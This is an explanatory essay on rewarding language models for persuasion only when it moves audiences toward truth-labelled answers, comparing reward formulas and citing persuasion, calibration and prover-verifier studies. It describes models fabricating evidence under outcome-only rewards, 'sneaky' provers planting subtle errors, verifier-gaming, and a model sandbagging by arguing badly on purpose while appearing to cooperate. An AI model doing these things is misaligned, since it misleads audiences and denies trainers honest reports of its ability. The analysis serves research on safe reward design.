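# Rewarding Language Models for Persuasion Only When It Moves People Toward Established Truth

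## Persuasion as a training goal

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have become good at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that in text conversations about British policy questions, models moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Developers can also train a model specifically to persuade by rewarding it whenever an audience's beliefs change. A model trained that way learns whatever changes beliefs, whether or not the reasoning is sound. One possible remedy is to reward the model only when beliefs move toward an answer already established as true.

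### Belief as a number

Suppose a woman with a heavy cold is thinking of asking her doctor for antibiotics. The claim "antibiotics do not cure a cold" is true, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. She doubts it and gives it a probability of 0.3, where 0 means certainly false and 1 means certainly true. This probability is her belief in the claim, which philosophers also call her credence. After talking to a chatbot for ten minutes, she gives the claim a probability of 0.7. Her belief shift is her belief after the exchange minus her belief before it, or 0.4.

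The sign of the shift depends on which claim the speaker is arguing for. If an online pill seller had talked to her instead and lowered her belief in the true claim from 0.3 to 0.1, the shift would have been −0.2. But the seller would have been arguing that antibiotics do cure colds, and her belief in that claim would have risen from 0.7 to 0.9, so the seller would have counted the conversation as a success, with a shift of +0.2.

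Here the persuader is the model that argues, and the audience is the person or model whose belief it tries to change. Persuasion can be measured by how far the audience's belief shifts or by asking people whether a text is convincing. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) compare each reader's position before and after reading instead of asking whether the text is convincing, because a reader can admire an argument without changing her mind. Most experiments on people, including theirs, record agreement with a political statement on a rating scale, which is similar to a probability but not the same.

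### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted toward those that earn more. Researchers can train a persuader this way by having it write several arguments to the woman with the cold, scoring each by how far it would move her, and changing the model's internal parameters so that the higher-scoring arguments become more likely. Nobody has to specify what a good argument looks like. Real listeners are slow and expensive, so researchers usually use a second language model as the audience. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small open model played the prosecutor, and a larger model played a juror who reported a probability of conviction after each of three speeches.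 With a sceptical juror who began at 0.1, the average shift in the juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 over 100 training steps.

Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, that prosecutor trained on an outcome-only reward, which depends on the final belief and not on how the persuader brought it about. An explanation of viruses and bacteria that takes the woman to 0.7 gets the same reward as an invented clinical trial that takes her to 0.7. Rewarding each turn does not change this by itself. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, rewarded a persuader after every turn for the change in a simulated listener's attitude, as well as for the final result. Its proposals won full acceptance in 52.5% of test conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained on the result alone. But the rewards for each turn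 add up to a fixed multiple of the total change in attitude. They help the model learn which remark worked, and they carry no information about whether it was true.

Trainers often cannot measure the audience's belief after every attempt the model makes, so they use a reward model, a separate model trained on past examples to predict the score an output would have received. If it is trained on thousands of conversations with beliefs recorded before and after, it can estimate how far a new message would move the audience, and reinforcement learning can use that estimate as its reward. Another option, which takes less compute, is to leave the persuader unchanged, have it draft a dozen replies, and show the audience only the one the reward model ranks highest. A reward model of this sort is one kind of proxy judge, a model or quick human rating that stands in for the real belief of the intended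 audience.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes the target of optimisation. Before training, belief shift might be fair evidence of a good explanation, because an ordinary chatbot asked about colds mostly explains. But training reinforces anything that increases belief shift. In the Old Bailey experiment, fabrications (claims offered as evidence that the trial record did not support) rose more than fourfold. The effect is not always so large. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned two models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred, and the share of pitches that misdescribed the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60% for one of them.

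### What made models more persuasive, and less accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied how much more persuasive developers can make a model, and by what means, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025). They ran three survey experiments with 42,357 adults in the UK, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The models were assigned 707 positions in total, balanced between left and right. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers estimated each effect by comparing participants' later opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

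A model prompted to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.34 points on average, and one prompted to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points, or 27% more. Prompts to appeal to the listener's moral values or to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the listener added only 0.43 points. Model size had a larger effect, about 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training.

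The 2025 preprint also tested two kinds of post-training, which is further training after a model's initial training on a large body of text. One was supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate chosen examples, here some 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. It added 0.26 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The other used a reward model, built from GPT-4o and trained on 56,283 conversations to predict belief change, to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3 on open models from the Llama family, and 0.63 to a baseline of 9.8 on commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily. The smallest Llama tested, which can run on a laptop, rose from roughly 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

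Which training method works seems to depend on the set-up. Dalmiere and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on 835 American readers and found nearly the reverse. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over a version trained only on conspiracy texts, and further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added just 0.03. Their participants read fixed texts and could not reply.

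Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and had a model with web search score each for accuracy from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The claims averaged 77, and 81% scored above 50, the study's threshold for calling a claim accurate. Accuracy was respectable overall, but the changes that raised persuasion tended to lower it.

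| Change to the model | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to fabricate, in place of instruction to use facts (largest Llama) | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

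The instruction to use facts was the most persuasive, but it made the most persuasive models less accurate. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with this instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions. In the conversations that the analysis predicted would be most persuasive, opinion moved by 15.9 points and 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

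The number of checkable claims in a conversation best predicted persuasion, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more movement. Once the authors controlled for that number, inaccurate claims had no additional effect, and the bottom row of the table shows that an explicit instruction to fabricate did not increase persuasion. They therefore do not conclude from these figures that lies persuade. Their evidence suggests that inaccuracy is a by-product of packing in information. They conclude that optimising for persuasion "may come at some cost to truthfulness", and they doubt that people outside a paid survey would sit through long political arguments with a chatbot.

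The experiments differ from the proposal examined here in two ways that limit their relevance to it. There is no agreed true position on fossil fuels or public sector pay, so the models could not have been rewarded for moving people toward one. The reward model chose among the persuader's replies but never altered the persuader, so the study provides little evidence about what sustained reinforcement learning on human belief would do.

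### Adding a condition of truth

The 2026 experiments with debaters suggest that audiences do not reliably filter out false claims, so a persuader may have little incentive to be accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues report that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If a listener cannot tell a real trial from an invented one, the trainer cannot use her change of mind to judge whether the claims were true, and the reward needs another source of information about the truth.

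The trainer could instead instruct the model to say only accurate things. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a test of roughly this approach, in which a model was told to raise belief in conspiracy theories using only accurate information. Even when the model went along with the task, it achieved only 64% of the effect of an unconstrained model. But belief in the conspiracies still rose somewhat, because true facts selected and presented together without context can imply a false conclusion. This is one argument for rewarding persuasion only when the conclusion is true.

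A persuader limited to true conclusions may still be able to change people's minds. Conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and *Just the Facts* (2026) found that this effect persisted when participants knew the AI's persuasive goal, when its replies were half as long, and when a single tailored message replaced the dialogue. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was told to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. Those experiments involved no training under a truth condition, but they suggest that evidence accounts for much of the effect when the belief being challenged is false.

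The proposal is to train a persuader by reinforcement learning on how far it moves an audience's belief, and to reward only movement toward the answer that a truth label marks as correct. A truth label marks a claim as true or false, and whoever sets it must do so independently of both the persuader and the audience. If the claim about antibiotics and colds is labeled true, the chatbot that moved the woman from 0.3 to 0.7 earns a reward, and the pill seller's chatbot earns none. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a general-purpose persuader on human belief change under this condition, so the evidence has to come from closely related work.

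The training depends heavily on the source of its truth labels. There is an established medical answer on whether antibiotics treat colds, but many disputed questions have no comparable authority, and a wrong label would train the model to talk people out of true beliefs. The reward also depends on measuring the listener's belief. A simulated listener may react to things that would not move a real person, and the belief a real person reports right after the conversation may not last. Among people whom Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

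The condition also applies to the conclusion but not to the arguments used to reach it, so a chatbot that invents a clinical trial to convince someone that antibiotics don't work on viruses gets the same reward as one that explains what a virus is. The model may learn a settled habit of arguing for what is true, or it may learn a general skill at persuasion, which a pill seller could then use.

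## What exactly the reward pays for

At least four formulas fit the goal of rewarding persuasion only when it moves people toward the truth. They give nearly the same rewards when the persuader knows the answer and the audience has it wrong. When the persuader is unsure, the rewards diverge, and three of the four formulas reward the persuader for making the audience more confident than the evidence justifies.

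### Four formulas

The audience's belief in a claim is m0 before the exchange and m1 after it. The truth label s is +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one.

The signed-shift rule gives a reward of s(m1 − m0), so it rewards movement toward the truth and penalizes movement away from it by the same amount. The positive-only rule also rewards movement toward the truth but never goes below zero, which is the literal reading of "only". The gated rule gives m1 − m0 if the claim is true. If the claim is false, it gives a constant, k, whatever the audience ends up believing. The Brier rule uses the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. It is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. The reward is the drop in the audience's score between the start of the exchange and the end.

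The last two columns below apply each rule to the woman with the cold and the true claim that antibiotics do not cure it.

| Rule | Reward if the claim is true | Reward if it is false | Chatbot moves her from 0.3 to 0.7 | Pill seller moves her from 0.3 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed shift | m1 − m0 | m0 − m1 | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| Positive-only | m1 − m0, never below 0 | m0 − m1, never below 0 | +0.40 | 0 |
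| Gated | m1 − m0 | k | +0.40 | −0.20, or k |
| Brier | (1 − m0)² − (1 − m1)² | m0² − m1² | +0.40 | −0.32 |

The gated rule has two entries for the pill seller because its reward depends on how the scored claim is worded. If the trainer scores "antibiotics do not cure a cold", the label is true and the seller loses 0.2. If the trainer scores the seller's own claim, that antibiotics cure a cold, the label is false and the seller gets k. The other three rules give the same reward for a claim and its negation.

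The Brier reward equals the signed shift multiplied by the sum of the audience's errors before and after persuasion. The woman's errors were 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1, so both rules give the same reward in her case. The rewards usually differ. For example, moving someone from 0 to 0.2 on a true claim earns 0.36 under the Brier rule and moving someone from 0.8 to 1 earns 0.04, while the signed-shift rule gives 0.2 for each.

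All four formulas involve the starting belief, m0. Liu and colleagues reward the change in a listener's attitude rather than its final level because rewarding the level would credit the persuader with "a receptiveness it did not create". But the subtraction makes no difference to that part of the reward under their form of reinforcement learning, which samples several attempts at the same conversation and scores each against the group's average. Every attempt starts from the same simulated listener, so the starting belief cancels. It also cancels for the signed-shift, gated and Brier rules, but not for the positive-only rule, which has a kink at m0. With human audiences, the starting belief doesn't cancel as neatly because each attempt involves a different person.

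### What pays best when the persuader is unsure

Suppose 70% of the claims that a persuader model cannot tell apart from a given claim are true. The model's probability for that claim, p, is then 0.7. The model never has to report p during training, but its rewards average out over many such claims, so its average reward reflects a 70% chance that the claim is true, even if the model could not state that number.

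Under the signed-shift rule, the persuader gains m1 − m0 with probability p and loses it with probability 1 − p, so its average reward is (2p − 1)(m1 − m0). When p is 0.7, this is 0.4 times the shift. If the audience starts at 0.5, the persuader earns an average reward of 0.08 for moving it to 0.7 and 0.20 for moving it to 1. The average reward is linear in m1, so it is highest at a final belief of 1 if p is above a half and 0 if p is below. A persuader that is 51% sure therefore does best by pushing as hard as one that is 99% sure.

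The same problem arises when models are trained to state their own confidence. *SanSi* (2026) notes that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has its highest expected value when the model puts all its probability on one option, so it "trains the answer, not the probability". *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured the result on questions that require combining facts from several passages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on correctness got 63.0% of them right, and its stated confidence differed from its real accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. On six other sets of questions the gap was 46 points, up from 40 before training. These experiments involve no audience, but the arithmetic carries over because the persuader's choice of m1 takes the place of the model's choice of a confidence.

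To fix this, they added the Brier score to the reward. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually holds. The logarithmic score is another, and researchers have used it to train models on readers' forecasts. With the Brier term in the reward, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 37 points to 3, while accuracy barely changed, at 62.1%.

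Applied to an audience, the Brier rule gives an expected reward of (m0 − p)² − (m1 − p)². The first term is fixed before the conversation starts, so the expected reward is highest when m1 equals p. With p = 0.7 and m0 = 0.5, bringing the audience to 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.04, while bringing it to 1 gives 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. The penalty is appropriate because, if 30% of such claims are false, an audience pushed to certainty every time has an average squared error of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for an audience left at 0.5. The signed-shift rule would have given those conversations an average reward of 0.20.

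The gated rule has an expected value of p(m1 − m0) + (1 − p)k. The second term is the same whatever the final belief m1, so k cannot change which m1 is best. Once the claim is fixed, the persuader does best by pushing belief to 1, however large the penalty for false claims and even if it thinks the claim is only 5% likely to be true.

Under the positive-only rule, pushing the audience up to certainty earns p(1 − m0) on average, and pushing it down to zero earns (1 − p)m0. Pushing up earns more only when p is greater than m0, so the persuader argues for whichever side the audience underrates and pushes its belief all the way to 1 or 0. If the persuader considers a claim 70% likely and the audience starts at 0.8, arguing up can move the audience by only 0.2 and earns 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 on average. Arguing down can move it by 0.8 and is rewarded 30% of the time, with no penalty otherwise, so it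 earns 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The persuader therefore does best by convincing the audience that a claim that is probably true is false.

The figures below are average rewards for p = 0.7 and k = 0. The best of the three endings for each starting belief is in bold.

| Rule | From 0.5 to 0 | From 0.5 to 0.7 | From 0.5 to 1 | From 0.8 to 0 | From 0.8 to 0.7 | From 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
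| Signed shift | −0.20 | 0.08 | **0.20** | −0.32 | −0.04 | **0.08** |
| Positive-only | 0.15 | 0.14 | **0.35** | **0.24** | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gated | −0.35 | 0.14 | **0.35** | −0.56 | −0.07 | **0.14** |
| Brier | −0.45 | **0.04** | −0.05 | −0.48 | **0.01** | −0.08 |

The Brier rule looks best on these figures, but it rewards the accuracy of the listener's belief rather than of what the persuader says. A sceptic who starts at 0.5 and moves only halfway toward the confidence she hears will reach an accurate belief of 0.7 only if the persuader sounds 90% sure. A model trained on listeners like her learns to overstate, and a trusting listener who hears the same words ends up at 0.9.

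The differences between the rules also shrink as the persuader learns more. If it is certain that a claim is true, every rule gives its highest reward for raising the audience's belief in the claim to 1. A trainer who restricts the reward to well-established facts the model already knows could use the signed-shift rule and lose little.

### When the model picks its side

The cases so far fix the claim and let the persuader move belief in either direction. A trainer can also pose a question and let the model decide which answer to defend, or whether to defend one at all. The gated rule works differently here because the model can now avoid the constant. If k is zero, the reward for defending a side is that side's probability times how much further the audience's belief in it can rise. This is the same as the positive-only rule, so it also rewards the model for talking the person at 0.8 down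 to 0.

A penalty for false claims partly fixes this. With k = −0.25, both directions in that example earn 0.065, and with any heavier penalty the likelier side earns more. If silence earns zero, the penalty also determines when the persuader should keep quiet. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz that awards 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A rational player abstains whenever its chance of being right is below t. A persuader's reward for being right is the room left for the audience's belief to rise, instead of 1, so a fixed penalty gives a different threshold for each audience. With k = −1, the persuader should speak to someone whose belief in the claim is 0.1 if it is at least 53% sure, and to someone whose belief is 0.9 only if it is at least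 91% sure. To keep the same threshold for everyone, the trainer would have to scale the penalty to the room left.

Tan and colleagues also show that a badly weighted reward can favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the trainer subtracts twice the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages −0.12 if it tries its best and reports 0.3, but gets 0 if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports zero confidence. A persuader that chooses its own claims could similarly exploit a reward based only on the audience's final Brier score. It could defend an absurd claim, let the audience reject it, and get a perfect score. Rewarding improvement instead prevents this, because the audience already rejected the claim before hearing the argument.

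*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) measured how often models choose the true side in consultancy, where one model argues for an answer to a weaker judge who can question it. Models free to choose picked the correct answer in 88% of questions about a text, 84% of questions without one and 71% of questions involving images. When they chose wrongly, the judge did worse than when the researchers had told a consultant to defend a wrong answer, plausibly because a model's own mistakes look more convincing. The experiment did not train models to persuade, but at 71% accuracy the signed-shift rule would still give an average reward of 0.42 times the shift. It would therefore keep rewarding maximum confidence while 29% of listeners moved toward a falsehood.

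### When the trainer assigns the side

Persuasion experiments more often assign the persuader a side. The Old Bailey prosecutor always argued for conviction, and its reward was the signed-shift formula with s fixed at +1. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the usual form of consultancy, in which researchers tell the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. It also reports that judges agree with stronger consultants more often and become less accurate as a result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many human judges' errors to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

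When the reward includes a truth label, a persuader that obeys such assignments and is equally convincing on both sides gets an average reward of zero under the signed-shift rule. It can get more only by behaving differently when its side is false. Suppose a trainer tells it to argue that antibiotics cure colds, and the woman starts with a belief of 0.7 in that claim. The outcomes in this table are invented to show the incentives.

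| What the persuader does | Her belief in the false claim | Signed shift | Positive-only | Gated | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues well for it | 0.7 to 0.9 | −0.20 | 0 | k | −0.32 |
| Refuses, and she is unmoved | stays at 0.7 | 0 | 0 | k | 0 |
| Argues badly on purpose | 0.7 to 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | k | 0.13 |
| Argues the other side | 0.7 to 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | k | 0.40 |

When a model is told to argue for a falsehood, the signed-shift and Brier rules reward refusing more than obeying, and reward arguing the other side most. Arguing badly on purpose also earns some reward. Designers should worry about this outcome most, because it teaches the model to underperform while appearing to cooperate. Under the positive-only rule, arguing well for the falsehood is penalized no more than refusing.

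The gated rule does not discourage any of the four. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a small case with the same structure in *TruthRL*, which trains models to answer questions truthfully. If a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know" responses, all receive −1, and training compares each response with the group's average, then the model learns nothing from any of them. Every argument for a false claim would likewise receive k, which would equal its group's average. A trainer would get much the same model by deleting the false claims from the data and rewarding persuasion alone on the rest.

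If belief in false claims is low after training, the designer therefore needs to find out how the model is producing this. Refusals are easy to count, especially if the model has an explicit option to decline for zero reward. The designer can check whether the model has switched sides by asking a reader who knows neither the label nor the assignment which side the text supports. Sabotage is harder to detect because the text still supports the assigned side, only weakly.

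A gap in persuasiveness between true and false claims proves little on its own. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* that models persuade better when they defend positions they already hold, even without training. They used moral and subjective questions with no truth labels, and inferred a model's belief from the stance it took consistently when questions were repeated and reworded. The designer therefore needs a baseline, such as a copy of the model trained to persuade without labels and assigned the same false claims. The designer can also ask the trained model for the strongest case for a false claim, say for a debating class, when it has no reason to expect the reward to apply. If the argument improves sharply, the model has kept the skill and was withholding it.

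The trainer can avoid much of this by posing questions and letting the model choose a side, though that choice creates other problems. Assigned sides are still useful for testing, because they show how persuasively the model can argue for a falsehood when asked.

### Correct answers and agreement

Rewarding a persuader for moving people toward the truth is different from rewarding a model for being right. TruthRL does the second, giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of what anyone believes. A correct answer written in a form no reader would believe still earns +1, but it would earn a truth-conditioned persuader nothing. Experiments in mathematics have combined the two ideas by rewarding convincingness only when the solution is correct.

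Wei, Yang and colleagues trained their models on one set of factual questions. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could consult retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A version trained with only rewards of +1 and −1 gave more correct answers (60.3%) but was still wrong 39.5% of the time, because a wrong guess scored no worse than admitting ignorance.

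The reward for "I don't know" also affected the model's behavior. When "I don't know" earned −0.5 instead of 0, the model used it 15.4% of the time and gave wrong answers 26.9% of the time. When it earned +0.5, the model used it 33.7% of the time and gave wrong answers 15.8% of the time. Expected reward predicts a shift in this direction. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1, the model should guess when its chance of being right is above 25% in the first case, but only above 75% in the second. A persuader that may stay silent faces the same kind of choice, so these results are the closest available evidence on how a penalty and an opt-out would work together, although the experiment did not test persuasion.

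A reward can also depend only on agreement, regardless of the facts. Cheng and You (2025) used such a reward in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* to train a small Llama model to move a simulated listener's stance toward a target position. They borrow from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which the listener knows the speaker's policy for revealing information and updates her beliefs by the laws of probability. Her belief after the exchange must, on average, equal her belief before it, so a speaker rewarded in proportion to her final belief gains nothing on average, whatever he does.

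A truth label changes that result. Suppose the listener assigns a claim a probability of 0.3, and 30% of such claims are true. If the speaker always reveals the answer, the listener moves to 1 on true claims and to 0 on false ones, so the average reward under the signed-shift rule is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. With an ideally rational audience, a speaker can earn a truth-conditioned reward only by being informative. Real audiences are less careful. Even the sceptical Old Bailey juror ended up close to certain after the prosecutor had trained, which would be unlikely if the juror were discounting for the speaker's motives.

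A cruder reward depends on whether the audience agrees with the model at the end, whichever side the model takes. The easiest way to earn it is to say what the audience already thinks. Carro and colleagues described to models a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's own view, then let the models choose a position to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side. A truth-conditioned reward gives no credit for this. If the woman is 70% sure that antibiotics cure colds and the chatbot agrees with her, the signed-shift rule gives zero reward when her belief doesn't change and a negative reward when she becomes surer.

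### Hard cases

A persuader can gain little reward from an audience that already believes the truth. If a listener assigns a probability of 0.95 to a true claim, the persuader can gain at most 0.05 under the signed-shift rule and 0.0025 under the Brier rule. *ToMAP* (2025) trains persuaders on shifts in a simulated listener's agreement, and rescales the reward because agreement that is already high is harder to raise. With a truth label, that rescaling would give extra reward for the last step to complete certainty, which the Brier rule rewards least.

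The training audience must include people who are already right, and the reward must penalize misleading them. Rewards are larger for people who are wrong, but a persuader trained only on them could get the maximum reward by contradicting everyone. Suppose instead that half the audience assigns the truth a probability of 0.8 and the other half assigns it 0.2. A persuader that always reverses people completely moves the first group to 0 and the second to 1. Its average reward is 0 under the signed-shift rule, −0.16 under the Brier rule, and 0.40 under the positive-only rule, not far below the 0.50 that a persuader who always knew the truth would get.

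The formulas leave open when to measure m1. The timing matters more if some shifts in belief fade proportionally faster than others, because the most effective argument at the end of the conversation may then not be the most effective a month later. For example, one argument might move a listener from 0.3 to 0.9 but leave her at 0.35 after a month, while another moves her from 0.3 to 0.6 and leaves her at 0.55. Measured at the end of the conversation, the first earns a reward of 0.60 and the second 0.30. Measured after a month, the first earns 0.05 and the second 0.25. A trainer who wants lasting beliefs therefore has to wait and base the reward on a later measurement.

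Rewarding each turn separately adds a further problem for the positive-only rule. A persuader can lower someone's belief in a true claim from 0.8 to 0.2 without penalty, then raise it back to 0.8 and receive a reward of 0.6, even though her belief hasn't changed overall. Under the signed-shift rule, the two shifts cancel and the total reward is zero.

Claims that are true only with qualifications cause trouble for all four rules. One example is "antibiotics do not help a sore throat". Viruses cause most sore throats, but some are strep throat, a bacterial infection that antibiotics do treat. If a fact-checker marks the claim true, a persuader that leaves out strep and raises the woman's belief in the claim from 0.4 to 0.95 gets a reward of 0.55 under the signed-shift rule. One that mentions strep and raises her belief to 0.8 gets 0.40. The Brier rule also gives the omission a higher reward,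 0.36 compared with 0.32.

A label between true and false helps only the Brier rule. If the fact-checker labels the claim 0.85, that rule gives a reward of 0.20 for the qualified version and 0.19 for the unqualified one. The signed-shift reward is still linear with a fractional label, so it is still highest when the persuader pushes the woman's belief to the extreme. Even with the Brier rule, a label of 0.85 is ambiguous, because it might mean that the checker is 85% sure or that the claim holds for 85% of sore throats. The woman needs to know which kind she has. Splitting the claim into one about viral sore throats and one about strep, and labeling each, would be better. But that takes more work from whoever writes the labels, and it makes the persuader's reward depend on how finely they divide the question.

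## Mathematics experiments that rewarded being right and convincing

Every grade-school arithmetic problem has one right answer that a computer can check, which makes it easy to reward a model for being both right and convincing. Researchers at OpenAI did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They worried that strong models would write correct solutions that nobody could check, so they wanted to train for legibility, meaning how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is right. Although they weren't trying to train a model to persuade, their method appears to be the closest anyone has come to training with a truth-conditioned reward.

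### Two models and two roles

The method uses two language models from the GPT-4 family. A large one, the prover, writes step-by-step solutions to word problems. A much smaller one, the verifier, reads each solution without the answer key and scores how likely it is to be correct. In the main experiments, the prover's initial training had used about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's. The problems came from a standard grade-school collection, plus 100,000 that ChatGPT generated, some of which may have wrong answers. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45.

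Before each attempt, a prompt randomly assigns the prover a "helpful" or "sneaky" role. The prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided they are correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and it describes the flaw as a study aid for the reader.

In each round of training, the researchers first show the verifier correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and adjust its scores until the correct ones rank higher. If it scores a correct solution 2 and an incorrect one 1, the training formula converts that gap to 73% confidence in the right ranking, and training widens the gap. Then they freeze the verifier and train the prover by reinforcement learning on the verifier's scores, using problems that the verifier never trained on.

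At the start of the next round, both models return to their original state, but the solutions from the previous round join the verifier's training data, so the new verifier learns to reject the incorrect solutions that the old one accepted. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, includes two sneaky answers to the problem about Shawna. The round-one answer correctly finds that Shawna is 9, then claims that 5 × 9 is 36. The round-three answer multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. All its multiplication is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

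### Combining the label with the score

Kirchner and colleagues tried two rewards that combine correctness with the verifier's score. One, which they called correctness-gated convincingness, gives a solution the verifier's score if the solution fits its role, and otherwise −2, a constant lower than practically any verifier score. For the helpful role, this is the gated rule with k = −2, applied to a model that picks its own answer.

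The other reward, signed relative convincingness, compares each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. For a solution that scores above average, the reward is the difference if the solution fits its role and the negative of the difference if it does not. For a solution that scores below average, the reward is −1, whether or not the solution is correct. This reward resembles the signed-shift rule for the more convincing solutions and gives the rest a flat penalty.

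The table applies four rewards to an invented batch of four solutions by a helpful prover. The average score is zero.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Correctness only | Convincingness only | Gated | Signed relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
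| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −2 | −1 |

The signed relative reward ranks a plausible wrong solution above an obscure correct one. Kirchner and colleagues designed it to prioritize convincingness and found that this helped training converge. Training went worse with the gated reward, even though it always ranks correct solutions above wrong ones, as their theoretical argument requires.

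They judged the training by how many steps the sneaky prover needed to fool each new verifier. With the signed relative reward, the number rose as the rounds went on. With the gated reward, it fell between rounds one and three and began to rise only from round five. The authors guess that the gated reward pushed the sneaky prover to get answers wrong at once and become convincing only slowly, so the two roles drifted into different writing styles. The verifier could then score well by recognizing the style, without finding the error. To test this, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. Under the gated reward, it could tell the roles apart throughout training. Under the signed relative reward, it could tell them apart at the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

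This is weak evidence against using a gated rule for persuasion. The problem arose because two roles wrote for one verifier that learned from both, whereas a persuader trained only to argue for the truth has no sneaky role for the audience to recognize. The authors also say they may have tuned the gated version poorly, and they never tested its solutions on people.

### What each reward produced

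To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues gave solutions to 75 paid contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each was valid, without scratch paper or a calculator. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would score 50%. The study had 15,983 judgments after the researchers removed four contractors who did no better than chance. They also left out problems that a model always or never solved, about a third of the total in each round.

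The researchers trained one prover only for correct answers, with no verifier. It became the most accurate prover, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer until they were largely unintelligible. Contractors checked them more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most. Kirchner and colleagues chart the contractors' accuracy without giving exact figures, but OpenAI says the contractors made nearly twice as many errors as on solutions from less heavily trained models.

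Another prover had no role and earned only the verifier's score. The researchers called this setup "iterative Goodharting", and it is the closest counterpart to an outcome-only reward. They ended each round when fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, because by then it had found text that the verifier scored highly whether or not the answer was right. Retraining the verifier on those failures generally delayed the drop in correct answers, and some larger verifiers lasted 8,000 training steps. People's accuracy in checking the solutions did not change significantly between rounds.

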